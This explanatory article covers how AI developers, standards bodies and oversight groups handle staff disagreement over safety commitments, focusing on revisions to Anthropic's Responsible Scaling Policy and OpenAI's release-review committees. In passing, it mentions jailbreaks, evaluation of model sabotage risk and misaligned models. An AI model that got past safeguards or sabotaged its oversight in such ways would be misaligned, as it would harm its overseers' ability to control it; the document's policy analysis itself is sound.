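# How AI companies, standards bodies and oversight groups handle internal disagreement over safety commitments

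## Safety commitments, and the ways people inside an organisation can oppose changing them

A safety commitment is an organisation's stated promise about what it will or will not do to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft and, in some cases, stop work if the necessary safeguards are not ready. Companies often revise these promises, and their staff do not always agree on whether to keep, change or drop them. Internal dissent is disagreement with an organisation's decision or policy among its own staff, members or appointed advisers. It can be a remark in a meeting, a formal complaint, a vote against a draft or a public resignation.

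Many safety commitments are conditional. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, called their general form the "if-then commitment". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises it as a rule that if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place. Karnofsky argued that this form lets people prepare for a catastrophe without first agreeing that it is near. A pause commitment adds that the company stops training or releasing the model if Y is not ready.

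The strength of a promise depends on small details of wording. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of companies' safety policies and counted as a commitment any statement that bound the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu rated plain descriptions such as "we test every model" at the strongest level, because the present tense in a policy document describes a standing practice. Zhu also listed six features that affect how a promise binds: its scope, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, how much the company discloses, and what follows from a given result. A company can therefore weaken a promise to test its models without removing it, for instance by raising the threshold at which testing begins.

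### From company policy to law

The loosest form of commitment is a company's own policy. In AI the main example is the safety framework, which links dangerous capabilities of a company's models to required safeguards. By late 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced one, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review by a panel of experts. Most of these frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and models that act autonomously. The company writes the policy, picks the tests and judges the results. It can also change the policy alone, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, found that AI companies' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design in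 its sample. There is no forum where a company must justify its safety decisions, and when one company lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to run internal controls, bring in an external auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, so the pressure to comply is political, investor and reputational, as Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explained. The wording is also soft, since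 it says companies "should" adopt the controls, as Eastland (2026) noted in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. A pledge shared by several companies still ought to be firmer than one company's own, because its rivals and whoever arranged the pledge would see a company abandon it. Earlier voluntary promises have an uneven record. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which companies did best on measures for marking AI-made content, such as watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

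A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or methods, such as those for managing the risks of an AI system. No single company can rewrite it. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but customers can require it in contracts and auditors can certify that a company follows it. Legislators can also give it legal effect. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the law the standard supports.

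Law is the firmest form of safety commitment, because a public authority can punish a breach and the company cannot repeal the rule. But the law does not always specify what a company must promise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Zhu notes that a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The company still drafts the framework and can loosen it, so a promise in it can be voluntary even though the law requires the company to publish it.

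This ordering, from policy to law, tracks how many parties outside the company have a say before a promise changes. It is a poor guide to how demanding the promise is, because a detailed company policy may require more of a developer than a one-page accord between six developers. The ordering corresponds more closely to enforceability, the degree to which someone other than the promiser can both establish a breach and attach a consequence to it. Under the White House accord, for example, an external auditor may establish that a company's controls have failed, but the report goes to a committee of that company's own board, and the accord provides for no further consequence.

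### Who makes the decision

How disagreement plays out depends on the kind of organisation. Developers are companies with a chain of command. Staff draft and advise, executives decide, and a board of directors oversees the executives. An engineer who objects to a release has no vote on it. Any influence she has comes from the quality of her argument, from colleagues who agree with her, and from any committee or channel the company has set up, whether by choice or because a law required it.

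Members of a standards body may be countries, companies or individual experts. Committees draft a text, members comment on it, and the body holds a ballot. The usual test is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues and does not require unanimity. A dissenting member therefore has formal standing that an employee lacks, though it needs the money and people to attend meetings.

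Oversight groups include government institutes that test models, expert panels that advise on risk, and outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit organisation that assesses AI models and the safety practices of their developers. These groups usually produce findings or recommendations, so their internal disputes are about what the group will endorse. On a panel, members comment on drafts and a chair or lead author settles the text. In an evaluation group, management settles it. Most oversight groups cannot order a developer to do anything, and many depend on developers for access.

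### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the most widely used account of what people do when they think their organisation is getting worse. Hirschman began with the troubled Nigerian railways and generalised to firms, political parties, schools and states. A dissatisfied customer or member has two active responses, exit and voice. Exit means leaving, whether by buying elsewhere, resigning or emigrating. Voice means trying to repair the relationship by complaining, arguing or organising.

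Exit is powerful, but a firm that loses staff often learns only that something is wrong, not what it is. Voice gives the firm far more information, but it takes time and effort and can bring reprisals against the speaker. It also tends to require many people, and a protest may never form because each person can hope that others will take on the effort and risk while everyone shares the benefit.

Hirschman's best-known claim is that easy exit can weaken voice. When a public school declines and private schools are available, the parents who would have pressed hardest for reform leave early because they care most about quality. The school then declines further. Managers may even welcome the departures because the complaints stop. Hirschman treats loyalty as an attachment that makes members slow to leave even though they could. The delay gives voice time to work, and loyal members have a strong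 motive to use it because they want to save the organisation.

Easy exit can also help, because management may listen to a member who can credibly threaten to leave and whose departure would hurt. The political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder went further in a 2017 formal model, in which voice works only if the speaker could leave and the other side needs the speaker to stay. But the model starts with a group that has already organised, so it cannot show that people with nowhere else to go have more reason to organise in the first place. The philosopher Brian Barry had objected on different grounds in 1974, arguing that leaving and speaking are separate decisions, so a person can do both or neither.

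Barry's point fits the AI industry well. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement, as Fortune (2026) reported. Coxon combined exit with voice, while the two employees used voice from inside. According to an earlier report in Fortune (2026), Coxon wrote that his colleagues stay because, although they understand the risks, they believe no rival would act as responsibly and that Anthropic therefore has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. This resembles Hirschman's loyalty. A person who thinks every alternative is worse has a reason to stay and argue, but also a reason to accept a weakened commitment. In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty delays exit, but it does not guarantee that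 those who stay will object.

### Five questions about any procedure

Much voice goes nowhere in particular. A message in a staff chat may start an argument, but nobody has to reply. Structured dissent is disagreement that passes through a set procedure with a named recipient, a duty to respond and a record. Procedures that claim to offer this vary a great deal, and five questions bring out the differences:

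- Who may object?
- Who must answer?
- Who decides?
- What does the organisation record?
- What protects the objector?

In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety framework includes the sentence "We test every model for biological weapons risk before release." Two days before a launch, an engineer finds in the logs that the company tested an earlier version of the model, then trained it for three more weeks. She believes the company has skipped a required test.

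Some people inside a company may not be allowed to object to a change in its safety commitments. The company may accept concerns from employees but not from contractors, or only from the team responsible for the safety test in question. A manager who receives a written objection may have no duty to reply. If a safety officer must answer within ten working days but the release is only a few days away, the reply may come more than a week after the release. In that case, a right to an answer is of little use unless the answer must come before the release or the objection suspends it.

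The people who review a safety objection may not have the power to act on it. If an employee objects to a launch, a safety committee might agree with her and recommend a delay, but the executive who set the launch date might overrule it. He would then be judging his own decision. If she had raised the problem only in conversation, there would be no record of it, and if the model later caused harm, the board could truthfully say it had never heard of the problem. A written objection with a written reply makes that harder, but it also exposes her to retaliation. Protection might mean a ban on dismissal, anonymity, or permission to show a regulator the logs behind her objection without breaking a confidentiality agreement. A company could handle objections well in every other respect and still receive none, because staff have seen what happened to the last person who complained.

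### Meaning, compliance and change

People can disagree about what happened, what a rule means, or what the rule should be, and each kind of disagreement needs a different procedure. The engineer's complaint appears to be about what happened. Suppose her manager replies that the test on the earlier version counts, because it was the same model in all important respects. They now agree about what happened but disagree about what "every model" means. Suppose the head of safety then accepts her reading but thinks the rule is wasteful, since small amounts of extra training rarely matter, and proposes allowing tests on "a representative version". The dispute is now about what the rule should be. People on both sides can move between these disagreements without noticing.

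When people disagree about what a commitment means, someone with authority to interpret the text needs to decide and give written reasons, so that the same reading applies to the next model. Small differences in wording can matter. When coding policies, Zhu treated a list after "including" as part of the promise, so that deleting an item changed the commitment, but treated a list after "for example" as illustration. If a company's staff have never agreed on such conventions, they will argue about them under deadline.

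A dispute over compliance mainly requires an investigator who can see the logs and does not report to the people running the launch. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that developers need an internal audit function for this purpose. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, he reasoned that pausing development costs so much that companies have a strong incentive to comply only on the surface. Protection against reprisal also matters most in these disputes, because the objector is in effect accusing colleagues of breaking a promise.

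A channel for reporting wrongdoing is the wrong place to object to a proposed change to a safety commitment, because an investigator would find no wrongdoing and close the file. Those who oppose the change need notice of it, time to comment and access to whoever can amend the text. They also need to know exactly which sentences are changing, and companies' public explanations are a poor guide to this. Zhu examined eight framework revisions for which the company gave some explanation, and found that for 252 of 392 material changes, a reader could not have learned both the change and its direction from that explanation. Staff may see fuller drafts than the public does, so this figure is only weak evidence of what they are told.

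Some changes to safety commitments are improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the companies' published policies, acknowledges that a company may have learned that its first promise was badly calibrated, but adds that outsiders can hardly tell adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them. An amendment can also change what later objectors can prove. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zhu, the later version refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. An engineer could have measured progress and compared it with the old figure, but under the new wording she would first have to convince others of what "substantial" means.

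## How a company rewrites its own safety policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from any AI company. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy. The RSP is an unusually well-documented case of a developer changing its own promises, because Anthropic keeps a public changelog and the man who led the largest rewrite has explained at length why he wanted it.

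### Who can change the text

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a formal role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog.

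Anthropic's policy gives employees no notice of a proposed change, no period for comment and no right to a reply. The company promises to gather internal feedback on its Risk Reports and pass it to the board and the trust, but it makes no such promise about amendments. Staff can report a suspected breach through a separate channel, but a proposed amendment is not a breach. The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes updates, makes judgment calls on what the policy means and is one of the people who receive reports of noncompliance.

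The public record is most detailed for the smallest changes. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists a redline, a marked-up comparison with the previous text, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for the two big rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and the second refers readers to a blog post.

### Nine versions

The table gives the main changes in each version and the direction in which they moved the company's obligations.

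| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Ties levels of capability to required safeguards, with a pause if the safeguards are not ready | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; allows six months between full evaluations instead of three; replaces specific test methods with general requirements | Both ways |
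| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Both ways |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removes all sophisticated insiders from the threats that "ASL-3" security must stop | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds roadmaps, Risk Reports and recommendations for the industry | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure |
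| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Defines the AI research threshold more clearly; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updates between reports | Unclear from the changelog |
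| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; cuts the number of staff entitled to fully unredacted reports; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions | Mostly looser |

Anthropic's safety policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. Version 2.2, which Anthropic called a minor revision, changed a single footnote but significantly narrowed what one level required. The old footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the company had to guard against, so a skilled employee acting alone still counted. The new one excluded that employee too. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) was more likely to cause than a theft. That argument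 is reasonable, but the edit took effect in the same month that Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into operation, so the company changed the standard's requirements just before declaring that it met them.

Version 3.4 affects dissent more directly, because it limits who is entitled to read the unredacted Risk Reports. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were. Now Anthropic must give the full text to at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted version. The company gave its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons. Under the same policy, Anthropic relies on readers of the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and there may now be fewer of them.

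### The shortfalls of October 2024

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its safety policy, it reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four failures to meet the letter of the policy. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, though the policy could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one field were not designed to establish the policy's safety margin, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold scale-up between a tested model and a dangerous one.

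Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. It dealt with the missing techniques by tracking such gaps, and it changed the rule in the other three cases. It extended the interval to six months, cleared up the ambiguity about placeholder tests, and replaced the sixfold margin with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling would affect the results.

It is honest for a company to change a rule it has broken if the breach exposed a fault in the rule. The ambiguity about placeholder tests was such a fault, because two careful readers could take the same sentence in opposite ways. The change to the sixfold margin is harder to judge. Anthropic said its techniques could not support confident predictions of that kind, and a rule that cannot be followed offers no protection. But the informal estimate that replaced the margin is also harder to enforce from inside the company.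 An engineer could have pointed out that a test did not establish a sixfold margin, whereas an informal estimate is difficult to prove wrong.

Of the changes, the new deadline looks most like a lowered standard. Anthropic doubled the interval between evaluations, although a week's grace would have covered the three-day delay. It said the short cycle forced teams to run frequent evaluations instead of better ones. That reason would have applied even if the tests had been on time, which counts in its favour. If it is correct, evaluations on the longer cycle should be more thorough, and Anthropic could have shown good faith by committing to check.

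Anthropic later wrote its own standard for such cases. In version 3.4 of the policy, it commits to avoid making its safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This commitment applies only to the goals in its roadmap, not to amendments to the policy.

### What version 3.0 removed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the old promise had always had an exception. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 greatly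 widened the exception to cover cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic left the widening out of the changelog's list of notable changes, where it said it was "maintaining" its commitment.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping ASL-3 protections in place. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and at the higher thresholds they include security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from taking model weights. People had generally understood the old policy to require that security of Anthropic alone. The company says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

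The policy still includes a duty to delay, in an appendix, that applies in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. The duty therefore does not apply in a close race with a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in.

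Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes two kinds of document in place of the old commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for security, alignment and safeguards, which the company calls public goals and not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve it too, which makes the policy stricter than a bare escape clause.

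The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was approaching. Under version 2.2, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming more difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. The change had little practical effect at the time, because Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the company was no longer obliged to do the same for its next model.

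### The case for the change

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. First, models had approached its danger thresholds, but testing could not establish whether they had passed them. Second, governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels by itself. Anthropic adds in the policy that if it alone stopped development, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

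Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and was excited about it, while many colleagues and allies were resigned to it. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and said a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He said the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators something to copy and build agreement about the risks.

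Karnofsky thinks the old RSP worked well when its targets were difficult but achievable. Making models resistant to jailbreaks required help from teams across the company, many of which had other priorities, and a publicly declared goal secured that help. The later safeguards had the opposite effect. Karnofsky saw no way to protect model weights from states within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, so staff could attempt long shots or hope the deadline never came.

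His most serious claim is that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, because everyone knew that declaring a model over the line could force a pause. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Even so, the policy's chief editor is admitting that the pause commitment was distorting the assessments it depended on.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alert anyone. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. He expects that a company that paused on such uncertain evidence would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He allows that a unilateral pause could be right in future, but has little confidence that anyone can write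 down the conditions beforehand.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep its promise to pause and honour it, keep it but use the escape clause when the time came, or openly drop it and add other measures. They preferred the last because they had never thought a pause likely, and believed that admitting real constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. But they also think Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability, so it had more than those three options.

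### The charge of a broken promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the fullest version of the charge in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP was a binding commitment and that he should hold the company to the thresholds in the text. He said staff dismissed his warnings that no company could secure its systems against state hackers and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it. He accepted that the policy had always allowed revision, but argued that if the promise had depended on what other companies did, the text could have said so plainly. He compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then uses a clause near the end of its privacy policy to change the promise and share them.

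Habryka had quoted earlier assurances from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Hubinger replied that he had been answering a narrower complaint, that the RSP failed to specify when Anthropic would pause. He said the RSP did specify this and that the later change to its text was a separate matter. He added that he had always tied the value of such policies to their becoming regulation, and that this now looked extremely unlikely.

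Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He answered the objection that a promise is worthless if the company can revise it at any time by saying that this revision had taken a year of hard work. He wants people to judge amendments on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is dishonourable.

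Both sides are partly right. Anthropic followed its amendment procedure and its text contained an exit, so it is hard to say that it breached the RSP. But it did break a promise that its staff had made in conversation, which no board had approved and no changelog recorded. Karnofsky's proposal to judge changes purely on their merits also defeats part of the purpose of a promise. Outsiders and employees want a commitment because they expect to disagree with the company later about the merits, or to lack the evidence to judge them.

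The complaint persisted into autumn 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic, because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give assurance about risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, relayed the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) along with a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei listed decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, including its support for California's safety law and its delay in releasing a model called Mythos. Past sacrifices are evidence about a company's character, and outsiders have to rely on that character once the company has removed the rule.

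### What staff argued about beforehand

Karnofsky's post is also the main public record of disagreement inside Anthropic before the rewrite. He reports "a fair amount of discussion", particularly within the company, about whether the roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the threat of a halt had. He argued that the threat had never made staff sacrifice everything else, and that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews would still give people a strong reason to deliver, but he granted that the question was open. He also received many questions during private previews of the new text, often from people worried that some audience would take the wrong message from it.

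An older dispute was about what ASL-3 security required. Karnofsky recalls that some people believed it had to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access to the model weights, while others thought the bar was lower. Version 2.2 of the policy adopted the lower bar.

This is thin evidence for a process that lasted a year. It shows that people raised doubts and that the project's leader knew of them, but not how many opposed the change, whether anyone had to answer them in writing, whether the board saw their arguments, or whether any sentence of the policy changed as a result. The process also falls short of structured dissent, because the person who received the objections was advocating the change, and the surviving record of them is his summary.

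Early results favour him on the point that staff disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October 2026. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and it had said from the start that it was moderately confident of success. The roadmap does not yet show what Anthropic will do when a goal conflicts with a launch.

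### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave themselves room

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a high-risk capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

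The trigger resembles the one in Anthropic's old footnote. But OpenAI starts with the stronger safeguards and needs a reason to weaken them, while Anthropic, under version 3.0, starts with the weaker set and needs a reason to strengthen them. OpenAI's arrangement is better for an employee who objects, because she can ask which rival prompted the change, what confirmation OpenAI has and where it gave public notice. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Williams and Freund warned that an escape clause would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot, and OpenAI has the same temptation.

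Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies less on any single trigger for revision. In the September 2025 version, the company commits to updating the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that its own adherence has slipped. It can then revise its thresholds, tests and safeguards. The February 2025 version stated more openly that Google DeepMind's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. A fixed review date helps staff, who know when to press their case. Anthropic's policy has no such date, and in 2026 it changed five times in under five months.

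### The new terms in use

Under version 3.4, the AI research threshold is met if, among other conditions, Anthropic observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year and can plausibly attribute much of the doubling to automation. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the effective scale of training grows ninefold, and at the doubled rate it would grow about 81-fold. The threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much. The July amendment added that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

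Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models as of 15 July, one week after that amendment, and concluded that they had not crossed the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that METR had calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

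On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company will be more candid when candour has milder consequences. Under the old policy, the same finding could have forced a halt, and he doubted that anyone could make it without pressure. Misleading investors in a prospectus also carries legal penalties, so the RSP alone does not explain the disclosure.

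The finding had little immediate effect. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The finding does make the appendix relevant, since a duty to delay could arise if a highly capable model is imminent and no competitor is close. Outsiders can hardly check whether that duty applies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details would help others go faster. He promised an account of where the company stood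 against the RSP.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that a pause in AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposed legislation including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Version 3.4 of the company's safety policy contains no such rule. The closest statement, in its appendix, is that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover.

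## Committees and boards that receive safety objections

Companies judge their own compliance with their safety frameworks, so an employee who disagrees with a judgment needs a reviewer who will hear the objection and can change the outcome. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, staff advise, the chief executive makes most final decisions, and board members can sometimes step in.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

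OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether to release a model. In May 2026, when it published a separate document for Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A release decision passes through four steps:

1. Staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a danger threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on how OpenAI will limit the harm and what risk remains.
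2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.
3. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and makes the final decision.
4. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the board can review that decision and require reports from leadership. The board can reverse it.

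An engineer who doubts the evidence has the best chance to object at the first step, because the Capabilities Report should include observations that affect how to interpret the results, and the Safeguards Report should list notable limitations. If she does not contribute to either report, she has no way to object within the release process.

The framework does not protect a minority view within the SAG. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning, but the chair makes final decisions when they are needed. The chair does not have to record how members split, write down the minority's reasons or pass them to leadership or the SSC. If four of nine members wanted to delay a launch, the file could accurately contain only a recommendation to proceed. The SSC could ask about disagreement, but only if it already suspected there was some.

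The SAG also depends on the people it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them, so a member who often recommends delay needs the executives she has delayed to reappoint her. Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. The SAG makes the final decision on a few earlier matters, such as whether the framework covers a borderline model. That decision matters because a model outside the framework gets none of the later review.

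OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The summary could reveal that leadership had rejected the group's advice, but only to employees who knew to request it. In April 2025 a former employee complained that safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept its promises. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the company had recently consolidated all safety governance under the SAG, which should at least make it clearer whom to ask.

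### What OpenAI's board committee can stop

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, weeks after it dismantled a team working on AI safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led the new committee, as Morris reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (2024). This meant he was helping to oversee his own decisions. The board gave the committee its present authority in September 2024, when Altman stepped down from the committee.

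In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by its non-profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions that preserved the powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the SSC had, and would keep, the authority to require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The business also agreed to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security, in line with existing practice. In these matters directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*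 (2025) lists similar conditions.

The SSC can therefore stop a launch that the SAG recommended and the chief executive approved. Its power over training is less clear. The memorandum covers safety practices in both development and deployment, but the only halt it mentions is to releases. A model can also do harm before release, and the committee may find it harder to act on an objection to continued training.

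The SSC also depends on the information it receives. Its chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the directors, including any additional safety information they get. An objection that did not reach the directors might therefore never reach him. The SSC can demand more information from leadership, but neither the framework nor the memorandum gives a dissenting SAG member a right to address the committee.

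The SSC's authority has some outside protection that a company policy lacks. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before materially changing that authority, and disputes under the memorandum go to a San Francisco court. These terms make it hard for OpenAI to remove the authority quietly, but they can't force the committee to use it.

The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, he was the only member of the non-profit's board who did not also sit on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, argued that this significantly undermined the non-profit's power to dismiss the company's directors, since its board members would mostly be dismissing themselves. The attorneys general required the non-profit to have, within a year, a second director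 who was not on the company's board.

The OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, later appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and the SSC, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Employees with serious safety objections now probably have at least one sympathiser on the SSC.

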